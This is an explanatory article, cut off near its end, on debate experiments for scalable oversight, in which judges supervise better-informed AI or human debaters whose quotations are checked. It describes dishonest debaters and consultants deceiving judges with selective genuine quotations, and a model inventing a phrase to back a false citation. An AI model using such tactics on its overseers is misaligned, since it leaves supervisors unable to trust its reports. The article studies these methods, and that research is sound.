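# Do debate experiments with verified quotations tell us about real oversight?

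## How does a debate experiment with verified quotations work, and what has it found?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, decides between them. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means methods for people or weaker models to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Since 2022 several groups have tested debate with human judges and with language models as judges. In the best-known experiments, the debaters have read a short story that the judge has not, and they support their claims with passages that the experiment's software verifies as word-for-word quotations.

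Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, people rate or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that would rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training teaches the model to sound truthful, though it may not be. Debate might help because an opponent who knows as much as the first speaker, and who wants the answer rejected, looks for the flaw, so the judge only has to follow the objection. This depends on an assumption that Irving and his co-authors made openly, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether it holds depends on how real judges respond to real arguments, so it needs testing.

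Debate is awkward to test because it is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check, and an experimenter who cannot check them either has no way to grade the judge. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues carried out in 2022. In sandwiching, the supervisors know less than the system they supervise, but someone outside the supervision knows more and can grade the results. In a debate experiment, the experimenter grades the judge against an answer key that no participant sees during the debate.

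Debate experiments can put the judge at a disadvantage in two ways. With a capability gap, the judge lacks reasoning, knowledge or skill, and would still lack it after reading everything the debaters have read. With an information gap, the judge hasn't seen something the debaters have. The experiments in this section rely on an information gap. The debaters have the source text, which is the document that settles the question, and the judge gets a brief look at it or none. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, turned to this design after debates without a hidden text produced no general gain. They recommend it partly because it forces the judge to rely on the debaters. Critics dispute whether the results transfer to other settings, such as those with a capability gap.

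A judge's accuracy in debates means little without something to compare it with. One comparison is the unaided baseline, the judge's accuracy when it answers without hearing any debater or adviser. With two options and no text, this should lie somewhere near 50%. The other is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. The experimenter assigns that answer at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback, with one expert who may be lying and one person who has to decide whether to believe it. The two comparisons answer different questions. If debate beat the unaided baseline and only matched consultancy, then hearing from an expert would have helped, but the opponent would have added nothing. (In a later variant, open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it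 chose itself.)

### One session, step by step

Michael and colleagues ran their sessions at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. The researchers used people as stand-ins for future AI systems because people were the strongest debaters they could get in 2023.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts that Richard Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Pang's team tested each question on two groups of readers, one with 45 seconds to look at the text and one with unlimited time, which gives a measure of the question's difficulty. Michael and colleagues kept the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right. They used two of each question's four answer options, the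 correct one and the wrong one that the untimed readers most often named as the best distractor.

They also left out questions that the unhurried readers said needed at most one or two sentences of context. A debater could settle such a question by quoting the right sentence. The judge would then get the answer directly from the quotation, and the experiment would be a poor test of argument.

All the texts are out-of-copyright science-fiction stories, about 27,700 characters long on average. Using fiction makes it easier to tell how much of a correct verdict came from the debaters, because a judge starts out knowing almost nothing about an invented plot, whereas she would bring some knowledge of biology to a debate about photosynthesis. The judges' opening estimates support this. In 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues ran no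 separate baseline with unaided judges, but these estimates serve much the same purpose.

The judge first reads the question and the two options and records a probability for each. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater take turns in that order, for as many rounds as the judge wants. On her turn, the judge can ask questions, demand evidence or explain her concerns, and she gives new probabilities, which the debaters see. The software withholds both speeches until both debaters have finished, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay might reveal which one is dishonest.

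Each debater may write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations, which the software confirms appear word for word in the source text. The judge sees these quotations highlighted in yellow, and a side panel lists them in the order they appear in the story. She can be sure that the quoted words are in the story, but not of what comes just before or after them or what the debater chose not to quote. In a round, two debaters can show her at most 500 characters of the story, about 1.8% of the average length.

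The judge also decides when to stop, and her score depends on it:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 and leaves at once scores −1, and the best possible score is zero. Because the score is logarithmic, a judge maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Continuing is penalized because debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the entire story, which would eliminate the information gap. The penalty is mild. A well-calibrated judge can expect a score of about −0.47 if she is 90% sure and about −0.40 if she is 92% sure, so even a round that moved her by two points would gain her more than the penalty takes away. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives to that debater's answer, with no penalty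 for length. The scores went into leaderboards, and participants were paid by the hour.

In one published transcript, the debaters argue about why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the story "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plan, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50–50. The honest debater quoted a passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge overlooked part of the honest debater's evidence and went to 70% for the wrong answer. After the honest debater protested, she admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the right answer, but asked how exactly Pashkov had framed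 anyone. The honest debater replied with a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car, and added that all this happens after the conversation the opponent kept citing. The judge ended the debate at 99% for the right answer and remarked that the opponent had contested none of this.

Michael and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a point, and they print it beside a consultancy on the same question. In the consultancy, the adviser was assigned the wrong answer and defended it for eleven turns. The judge asked what evidence a supporter of the other answer would use. Later she asked for the first 500 characters of the story, then the last 500. The adviser was obliging throughout and even mentioned the arrest, but called the case for the other answer a tough sell and never produced the sentence about the invoice in the car. The judge ended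 up giving the wrong answer a 60% probability and commented that the adviser might be hiding something.

### The first results: no gain

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY did not support the method. One large difference from the session above was that the judges could look at the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired fourteen experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong option in at most 500 characters and to attach one to three extracts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers tried to answer the questions with a 90-second time limit. For some questions they had only the full story, for others the story and both sides' extracts, and for others the story, extracts and arguments. The extracts raised accuracy. Adding the arguments did not clearly improve it further, and the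 workers did best with only the story and extracts. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey reported mistrusting the arguments, which seems reasonable because half of the arguments were for the wrong answer.

Neither argument in that study responded to the other, and rebuttal may be what makes debate useful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose the better half of a pool of judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, and allowed them to abstain. With the story and the extracts, these judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% when they also read the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. In a second set of sessions, with a stronger incentive to abstain, judges abstained more often, but the arguments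 again had no effect. None of the differences between reading and not reading the arguments was statistically significant.

Judges who had real extracts from the text gained nothing further from the arguments. This result does not refute debate as an oversight method, and the researchers did not claim that it did. They set a demanding test, which was whether arguments help a reader who already has a few minutes with the story and a selection of its most relevant passages. A supervisor in that position has a decent way of finding the answer herself, and may reasonably spend her time on that.

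### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues removed the judges' access to the story and collected 413 sessions. With human debaters, judges reached the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the practical ceiling on accuracy was about 92.5%, because the debaters, who had read the stories, considered some answers in the key debatable or plainly wrong.

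Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and their quotations revealed 3.5% of the story against 5.8%. So the judges of consultancies saw more of the source text and still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent's silence gives the judge some evidence, because a well-informed opponent would be expected to challenge a false claim. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge lacks that evidence. The 40% rate at which human consultants deceived the judge when arguing for the wrong answer is consistent with this.

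The evidence for the ten-point advantage is not very strong. The difference is significant at *p* = 0.04, but by a rough calculation the data are compatible with any advantage from almost zero to about twenty points. The researchers also did not assign sessions to conditions at random over the whole period. They devised consultancy only in June, four months in, and by then the group of participants had changed. The difference remained significant when they allowed for differences between individual judges, at *p* = 0.0487.

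Michael and colleagues also reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong, often more than one thing. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when the judge needed it. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They find these figures encouraging for debate, because they expect more skilful honest debaters to omit less evidence and more skilful dishonest consultants to conceal more. But dishonest debaters would presumably improve too, as they acknowledge, and each percentage describes only about two dozen sessions. The judges also made errors of their own. In 38% of the mistaken debates they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer the opening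 statements.

The same experiment included sessions in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, played the debaters and consultants before human judges. Debate showed no advantage in these sessions, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The main reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was also a repetitive debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for the human debaters. In its debate on "The Cool War", both sides cited the remark about disturbances near the United States turn after turn to support opposite conclusions.

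### Models as debaters and as judges

A few months later, Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which the judge couldn't see the story, using only language models as debaters. Every debate ran for three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words a turn and consultants up to 300, so that the judge would read about the same amount in either case. They filtered the QuALITY questions similarly but rather more strictly, keeping only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and rated as answerable and unambiguous.

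When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, a short program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. If it finds one, it labels the passage as verified. Otherwise, the passage stays in the transcript but is labeled as unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The program does not check anything else, including whether a quotation supports the claim next to it.

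To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had the model write sixteen versions of each speech. A second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to win. The strongest resulting debater, based on GPT-4-Turbo, produced the headline figures. With GPT-4-Turbo also judging, accuracy was 48% unaided, 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. Human judges scored 60% unaided, 78% in consultancy and 88% in debate.

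The human figures come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues selected these judges for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They did not select for accuracy, because anyone supervising a superhuman system would have no answer key to check accuracy against. The unaided 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain compares judges on different material. Both batches went through the same filter, and the gain is too large for the difference in questions to explain much of it, but the exact number is only a rough estimate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because it uses the same questions.

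The most common cause of a wrong verdict in debate, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In consultancy, the most common cause, present in 74% of cases, was that the judge had failed to extract the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues had found the same pattern among people, but it was less pronounced.

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters improve. They entered twenty debaters in a tournament and rated them on the Elo scale, which is used in chess, by how often the judge preferred their answer, regardless of whether it was correct. Debaters with higher ratings were better above all at defending correct answers, and when the researchers set copies of the same debater against each other, the judge was more accurate with the stronger ones. With consultants, the judge was less accurate the more persuasive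 the consultant was. These results are the closest thing in these experiments to direct evidence for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues call the evidence weak and note that their models had all had training that inclines them towards honesty.

Better speeches may help explain why model debaters succeeded here when GPT-4 had failed at New York University, but they cannot fully explain it. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used a GPT-4 model of the same kind, without the sixteen drafts, and debate still did better than consultancy. The two groups also used different prompts, judges and questions. The earlier failure may also have been smaller than it seems. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, that study had a margin of error of about twelve points either way, so it could only just have ruled out an advantage of the size Khan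 and colleagues later measured.

The contrast with Parrish and colleagues is harder to explain by chance. Michael and colleagues had offered three possible reasons for their better result: their debates could always go on for another round, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story. The later experiment is evidence against the first two. Human judges who read a finished transcript did exactly as well as those who questioned the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with three rounds, and the model judges did best after one or two. The most likely reason is therefore that judges could not skim the story, though the debaters had also changed, from freelance writers to debate-team members and then to language models.

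The two studies differ on how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. This matters in practice because a supervisor who knows when she is unsure can set the doubtful cases aside. In the non-interactive debates, Khan and colleagues found that dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%. Their judges were, if anything, underconfident. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, and were right 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. Part of the difference may come from the form the judges filled in, because Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95%.

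Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic reported related work in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). According to Khan and colleagues, he used QuALITY and a similar check on quotations, with a single turn of debate and no human judges. They say he was mainly interested in training the debaters by reinforcement learning, which neither of the other groups had attempted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also describes training debaters. On the questions it classes as hard, the judge was right 65.7% of the time in debate and 56.7% with a single consultant.

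## What exactly is the objection?

Critics of these experiments think that the judges get a kind of help that supervisors of AI systems will usually lack. No one critic sets out the whole argument, but their points fit together like this:

1. In the experiments with hidden stories, the judge lacks a text. She doesn't lack ability, and could answer the question herself if she read the story.
2. Verified quotations give her evidence that neither debater can forge, and the true answer has more of this evidence on its side than the false one.
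3. Real oversight questions, such as those in research, policy or tasks beyond human ability, have no text that settles them.
4. So judges' accuracy in these experiments does not predict their accuracy in real oversight.

Khan and colleagues accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that their strong and weak models differ "only in access to information", and that future models may be ahead in reasoning or some other skill. They also restrict their results to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation check, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They therefore concede premise 1 and the first half of premise 2. The second half, that the true answer has more evidence, is an empirical claim about particular texts and questions. Khan's team chose QuALITY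 partly because a long story also offers many quotations that make the wrong answer look right. But they reject premise 3, because they expect useful debates to rest on something the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, simulations or experimental data.

Premises 1 to 3 establish that the experiments differ from real oversight, but every experiment differs somehow from the situation it models. The conclusion also requires that the judges would have done worse without the hidden text and the certified quotations. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiments of Parrish and colleagues, genuine extracts helped the judges and arguments did not, which fits the critics' view. But in Michael and colleagues' study, the judges of consultancies saw more of the story than the judges of debates and were wrong more often, so the amount of certified text judges saw cannot explain debate's advantage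 over consultancy.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

The argument draws on three separate complaints: the gap between judge and debaters is one of information, the evidence is certified, and the question has a settled answer in a key. People treat them as one because a QuALITY experiment has all three features, for connected reasons. The experimenter hides the story from the judge to create the information gap. The judge then cannot check what the debaters say about the story, so the experimenter adds a program that certifies quotations. Because the story is short, several careful readers can agree on the answer, which gives the experimenter a key.

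*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest version of the complaint about the information gap. Kenton and colleagues describe the judge in earlier experiments as "*artificially*" limited to short verified quotations (their italics). They argue that a superhuman system would probably surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap in an experiment should ideally also come from differences in various abilities. They worry that this kind of experiment cannot fully test the advantages that theory predicts. In theory, debate allows a judge of very limited ability to supervise complex tasks accurately, but an experiment cannot show whether that is true if the judge is as able as the debaters. They do not claim that hidden texts make debate look better than it is.

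Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also observe that earlier experiments mainly used an information gap to simulate a capability gap, and they point out that this causes a measurement problem. A judge who reads a debate sees parts of the text that an unaided judge does not, so comparing the two credits debate with whatever the judge learned just from seeing those parts. Part of the gain that Khan and colleagues measured over unaided judges may have come from the quotations alone. Comparing debate with consultancy reduces this problem, since a consultant can quote too. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider consultancy too easy to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side.

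It is easy to design an experiment that has an information gap but no verified quotations or answer key. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a town should build a bypass. Both have read a file of residents' letters that the judge has not seen. No software checks what they say about the letters, and the question has no answer key.

Hiding the story makes the judge's task harder, but certifying quotations makes it easier, because each certified quotation gives her a piece of the story she can rely on. So critics who say the judge is artificially limited are objecting to a different part of the design than critics who say she is artificially helped.

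In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) conflate verified quotations with privileged access. Restating the objection by Kenton and colleagues, they write that verified quotations and privileged access to "ground-truth information" impose an information gap. Elsewhere in the paper, they contrast their design with those of Michael and Khan, who they say gave debaters "privileged access to ground-truth answers". This is inaccurate, because the debaters in those experiments had the story, from which they could work out the answer, but did not see the answer key.

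Their underlying complaint is still reasonable. They say researchers use QuALITY because it is convenient for simulating a capability gap, although reading comprehension is not a particularly complex task. They instead had a strong model debate in front of weaker models and people with no expertise in the subject. They also admit that every current experiment, including theirs, can only approximate supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

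An experiment can use certified evidence without hiding anything from the judge or having a correct answer to grade her against. For example, the judge and both debaters could read the same novel, and the debaters could argue about whether its ending is hopeful while software marks their quotations as genuine. Parrish and colleagues came fairly close to this when they gave judges real extracts along with the story itself, but the judges had limited time to read it and the researchers had an answer key.

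Besides grading the judge's decisions, an experimenter needs the answer key to pair one correct answer with one incorrect answer and assign a debater to each. Because the researchers also kept only questions on which unhurried readers agreed, a judge in these experiments can assume that exactly one of the two answers is right and that careful readers would know which. Someone supervising policy advice may instead have to choose between two bad answers, or judge a question on which well-informed people still disagree.

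Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this objection to their own experiments as well as earlier ones. They prompt language models to imitate honest and dishonest behaviour, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and they acknowledge that the methods they test may "only work so well on domains where ground truth is available".

Carro and colleagues explain why researchers nevertheless keep using answer keys. Subjects on which people hold strong opinions often have no agreed truth, which makes a judge's accuracy difficult to measure. If a debate changes the judge's mind on such a subject, she has not necessarily judged better. Several of the same researchers measured persuasiveness instead in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions. They first measured what the models believed, then compared how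 persuasive the models were when arguing for and against those beliefs. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, although in direct comparisons the arguments against their beliefs received higher ratings for quality. These findings cannot establish whether debate brought the judges closer to the truth.

Experiments often have an answer key without the other two features. Kenton and colleagues include what they call closed tasks, such as mathematics problems, in which the judge and the debaters see the same question and the same two answers. There is no article to hide or quote from, and the researchers grade the judge against the answers supplied with the dataset. Pallavi Sudhir and his co-authors also used school mathematics problems, but gave some of the debaters a calculator that the judge did not have. Their judge lacked a tool rather than a text, which is not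 quite the same as lacking ability.

### The exchange over the abstract

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected mainly to how Khan and colleagues had summarized their work. Commenting on the forum post that announced the paper, he wrote that the abstract was somewhat overstated in claiming that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. He wanted it to name the QuALITY dataset and to add that the debaters knew more than the judges but were otherwise similar to them. He wrote that future AI systems might differ from their supervisors in the same way, but that this was far from certain.

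Greenblatt made another point, separate from the three complaints, about how the team arrived at its design. He understood that debate had failed in other domains. If so, he thought readers should conclude that the team had found a case where debate works well, rather than that it had picked an interesting task and then discovered that debate worked on it. He did not treat the failures as evidence against debate in general. He guessed that models were not yet capable enough, because the weaker ones were too poor at judging and the better ones were too close to the debaters in ability for any effect to be measurable.

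Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, replied that the team would revise the abstract. He called QuALITY "a great testbed for debate" and agreed that the field needed results from other domains. The abstract now names QuALITY and describes the judges as lacking information "but otherwise as capable".

Valentine also described the team's failed attempts, a few weeks of debates in which GPT-4 was both debater and judge and nothing was hidden. Reading a debate mostly added noise to GPT-4's decision where it already answered well by itself, and it could not produce valid arguments as a debater where it answered badly. He didn't consider this strong evidence against debate, partly because the team had tried only briefly and had not trained the models. Another reason was that oversight needs a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model, which is a different problem from a model improving its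 own answers.

Once GPT-5 existed, Valentine wanted to see debates with nothing hidden and GPT-4 as the judge, on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4 alone. He would think less of debate if these failed to improve GPT-4's accuracy. He also noted that the team had tested its main finding, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, only on QuALITY. This leaves little disagreement between him and Greenblatt. Valentine defended the hidden story as a good place to start, but he did not claim that success there would predict success elsewhere.

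### Michael's reply about the size of the gap

A harsher critic looked at the error bars in the New York University study and concluded that its ten-point advantage for debate was in effect a negative result. Julian Michael disagreed, arguing that the benefits of debate should grow with the gap in expertise between the debaters and the judge. The gap in his study was small, because the debaters' only advantage was knowing a story that takes about thirty minutes to read. When the gap is that small, a judge can do fairly well in consultancy by questioning the adviser until she is satisfied, which leaves debate less room to do better. On this view, the study probably understated what debate can do.

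The gap was small for practical reasons. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about any story, because a judge who had seen quotations from a story would already know something about it. They therefore had to create a new gap for every judgement, and Michael estimated that each human debate already took about two hours of people's time. He said that the group was looking at other domains and larger gaps, and mentioned GPQA, a new set of graduate-level questions it had put together.

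This is a reasonable reply to the critic who thought the effect too small to matter. It also fits the null results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could read the story and so faced an even smaller gap. But that leaves open how well the reply answers the three complaints.

Michael's argument about the information gap helps only a little. It treats expertise as a single quantity, so a larger gap of any kind should make debate more useful. But a judge who hasn't read a story can still follow everything the debaters say about it, while a judge who can't follow a mathematical proof may not recognize a correct refutation, so a larger gap could make debate less useful for her. Michael does give a good practical reason for using stories: experimenters can supply a new story for each question, but they can't remove a judge's reasoning ability and then restore it. This explains the choice of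 design but doesn't show that the results would hold for a capability gap.

The reply does not address certification, where the shortness of the stories may count against it. When the whole text takes half an hour to read, a debater can show the judge much of what matters in a few hundred characters. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their approach would work when debaters need a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. They add that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from training that it cannot easily cite. If short quotations settle less in such cases, experiments on short stories overstate what debate can do, which is the reverse of Michael's conclusion.

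The answer key exists only because the gap is small. Anyone with half an hour can read the story, so researchers can ask several people the same question and keep it if their answers agree. As the gap widens, fewer people can write the key, and if the gap separates an AI system from every human, nobody can. Any experiment that reports how often judges were right needs a key, including those that Kenton and Carro prefer, so the problem isn't peculiar to QuALITY. A critic whose real objection is to the key is objecting to every graded test of oversight, and better results on harder graded questions would not answer her.

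## Does checking quotations favour the honest debater?

The second premise of the objection is that verified quotations give the judge evidence that neither debater can forge, and that more of this evidence supports the true answer than the false one. If both parts are right, the quotation check gives the honest debater an advantage, and judges should do worse without it. The first part is true almost by design, though the check establishes less than the word "verified" suggests. Whether the second part is true depends on the text and the question.

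### What the check certifies

The program that Khan and colleagues used checks only whether the quoted words occur in the story in the same order. It does not check whether they are relevant, whether the rest of the story is consistent with them, whether the surrounding sentences change their meaning, or whether they support the debater's conclusion. For example, if a story contains the sentence "It was a lie that the captain had sold the ship," a debater could quote "the captain had sold the ship" and have it marked as verified, even though it is false in the story.

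Misleading quotations are usually subtle. In the debate about "The Cool War", the dishonest debater's quotation was genuine and somewhat relevant, but it came from before the decisive events, and the honest debater had to point that out.

A quotation can be accurate without fully supporting the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models on 222 clinical questions based on four medical guidelines. The models had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guidelines. Software checked the wording, and another model judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In most of the other cases, they supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same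 guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the model had usually failed to quote support that was in the text. These models had no reason to mislead anyone, and a debater who wants to leave something out could presumably widen the gap between accurate quotation and full support.

Checking that a cited work exists also doesn't show whether the work supports the claim. Partly because of this limitation, automatic citation checks in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample.

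*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that adds the steps a string match leaves out. Code first discards any quotation that does not occur in the cited passage. A model acting as auditor then decides whether the remaining quotations show the claim to be true, show it to be false, or do neither. The auditor must also confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. In a debate, the opponent and the judge have to do that work. Giving it to an auditor would mean relying on a model's judgement again, which a string match avoids.

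Checking quotations automatically is useful because models can be bad at noticing false ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 had to decide whether a legal citation pointed to the right page. The page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City and did not contain the quoted words, which a string match would have shown. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and justified this with a phrase it had made up and attributed to the page.

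### A small model with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows when certification helps. Suppose the honest debater finds a supporting passage with probability 0.9 and the dishonest debater independently finds one with probability 0.45. If only one debater has a passage, the judge sides with that debater. Otherwise she guesses.

The honest debater alone has a passage in 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 of debates. Both have one in 0.405 and neither has one in 0.055, so the judge guesses in 0.46 of debates and is right in half of those. Her accuracy is

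0.495 + 0.46/2 = 0.725, or 72.5%.

If *p* is the honest debater's chance of having a passage and *q* is the dishonest debater's, the general result is

accuracy = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

Only the difference between *p* and *q* matters, which makes other cases easy to work out.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations certified, text favours the true answer | 0.90 | 0.45 | 72.5% |
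| Both debaters can forge quotations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Only the dishonest debater forges | 0.90 | 1.00 | 45% |
| Quotations certified, text supports both answers equally | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Quotations certified, text favours the false answer | 0.45 | 0.90 | 27.5% |

Certification stops the dishonest debater from raising *q* to 1 by inventing passages, but it cannot make *p* larger than *q*. The check therefore helps only to the extent that the text supports true answers more than false ones. If a text contains more quotable support for a false answer, a judge who relies on genuine quotations does worse than chance.

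In the QuALITY experiments, *p* was probably fairly high, because the researchers used only questions that careful readers of the story had answered correctly. But when Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%.

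In this model, certified quotations raise accuracy as much in consultancy as in debate. Suppose the judge believes a single adviser if the adviser produces a passage, and otherwise picks the other answer. She is right 90% of the time with an honest adviser and 55% of the time with a dishonest one, which averages 72.5%, the same as in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy in the real experiments must therefore come from something the model leaves out.

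The model leaves out the judge's ability to compare two passages and each debater's ability to answer the other's. Both sides have a passage in 40.5% of the modelled debates, and in those the judge can only guess. If she decided 80% of them correctly, her overall accuracy would be about 85%. A judge hearing a single consultant can't make this comparison, because there is no opponent to supply the second passage.

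This matters for the premise too. If the judge could decide 80% of such disputes correctly even when either passage might be forged, her accuracy would still be 80% with forgery allowed, rather than the 50% in the table. Khan and colleagues' concern about invented versions of the story suggests that she could not do this.

### Evidence on verified and unverified quotations

In a clean test, debaters could quote in two conditions, but software would certify the quotations in only one. The dishonest debater would have to know that no software would expose a forgery in the other condition. Khan and colleagues did not run this test, but they report several results in their appendices that come close to it.

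In one comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, the researchers allowed only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was lower with arguments alone than with both, in debate and in consultancy, which the researchers attribute to lying being easier without quotations. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because the combination is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

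This is the best evidence for the premise, and it fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that extracts helped readers but arguments did not. But removing quotations takes away both the story's text and the assurance that it is genuine, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show that an opponent is useless, because a debater who may only quote can still answer a misleading passage with a better one.

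In another test, the researchers took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the quotation labels, either removing them or switching one side's from verified to unverified. With their early instructions to the judge, its accuracy was about the same whatever the labels were, so the model was believing quotations whether or not they were labelled verified. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to explain the system more clearly, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

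So a model judge can learn from its instructions to use the labels, though Khan and colleagues note that judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. Kenton and colleagues adapted these instructions for their own reading tasks and told the judge that words in ordinary quotation marks also counted as unverified. However, relabelling does not show how much the check improves a normal debate, because the debaters wrote their speeches knowing about the check, and nobody rewrote them to include forgeries that might have succeeded without it.

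The relabelling test also shows how much harm an error in the check could do, because a judge who trusts the labels will turn against an honest debater whose quotations wrongly fail. This was rare in practice. The honest side's use of unverified quotations contributed to 3% of human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancy and none in debate.

Weaker models used more quotations that were invented or matched the story only loosely, while stronger models used longer, verified passages. Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo was the more persuasive debater. But the models differed in many other ways, and debaters should win less often when they use unverified passages if the judge discounts them. Of the 16 human judges who completed a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

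The consultancy results are harder to reconcile with the premise that checking quotations favours honesty. Consultants had the same quotation tool, yet the model judge was only six percentage points more accurate with a consultant than with no help. Dishonest consultants often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Checking that quotations are genuine gives the judge little protection when only one side chooses them.

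These results justify Khan and colleagues' caution about debates without verified evidence, but they don't establish that debate fails there.

### Debates with no check at all

A 2026 forum post describes a small experiment that tested debate with and without a way to check facts. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their states, political systems and histories, and then generated 106 questions about them. The questions were meant to require combining several facts and to involve some real uncertainty. Each came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

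Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question for three rounds, and both could see the description. The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in all. The judge read the finished transcript but not the description. The judge was the same 70B model in one set of trials and a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters in another.

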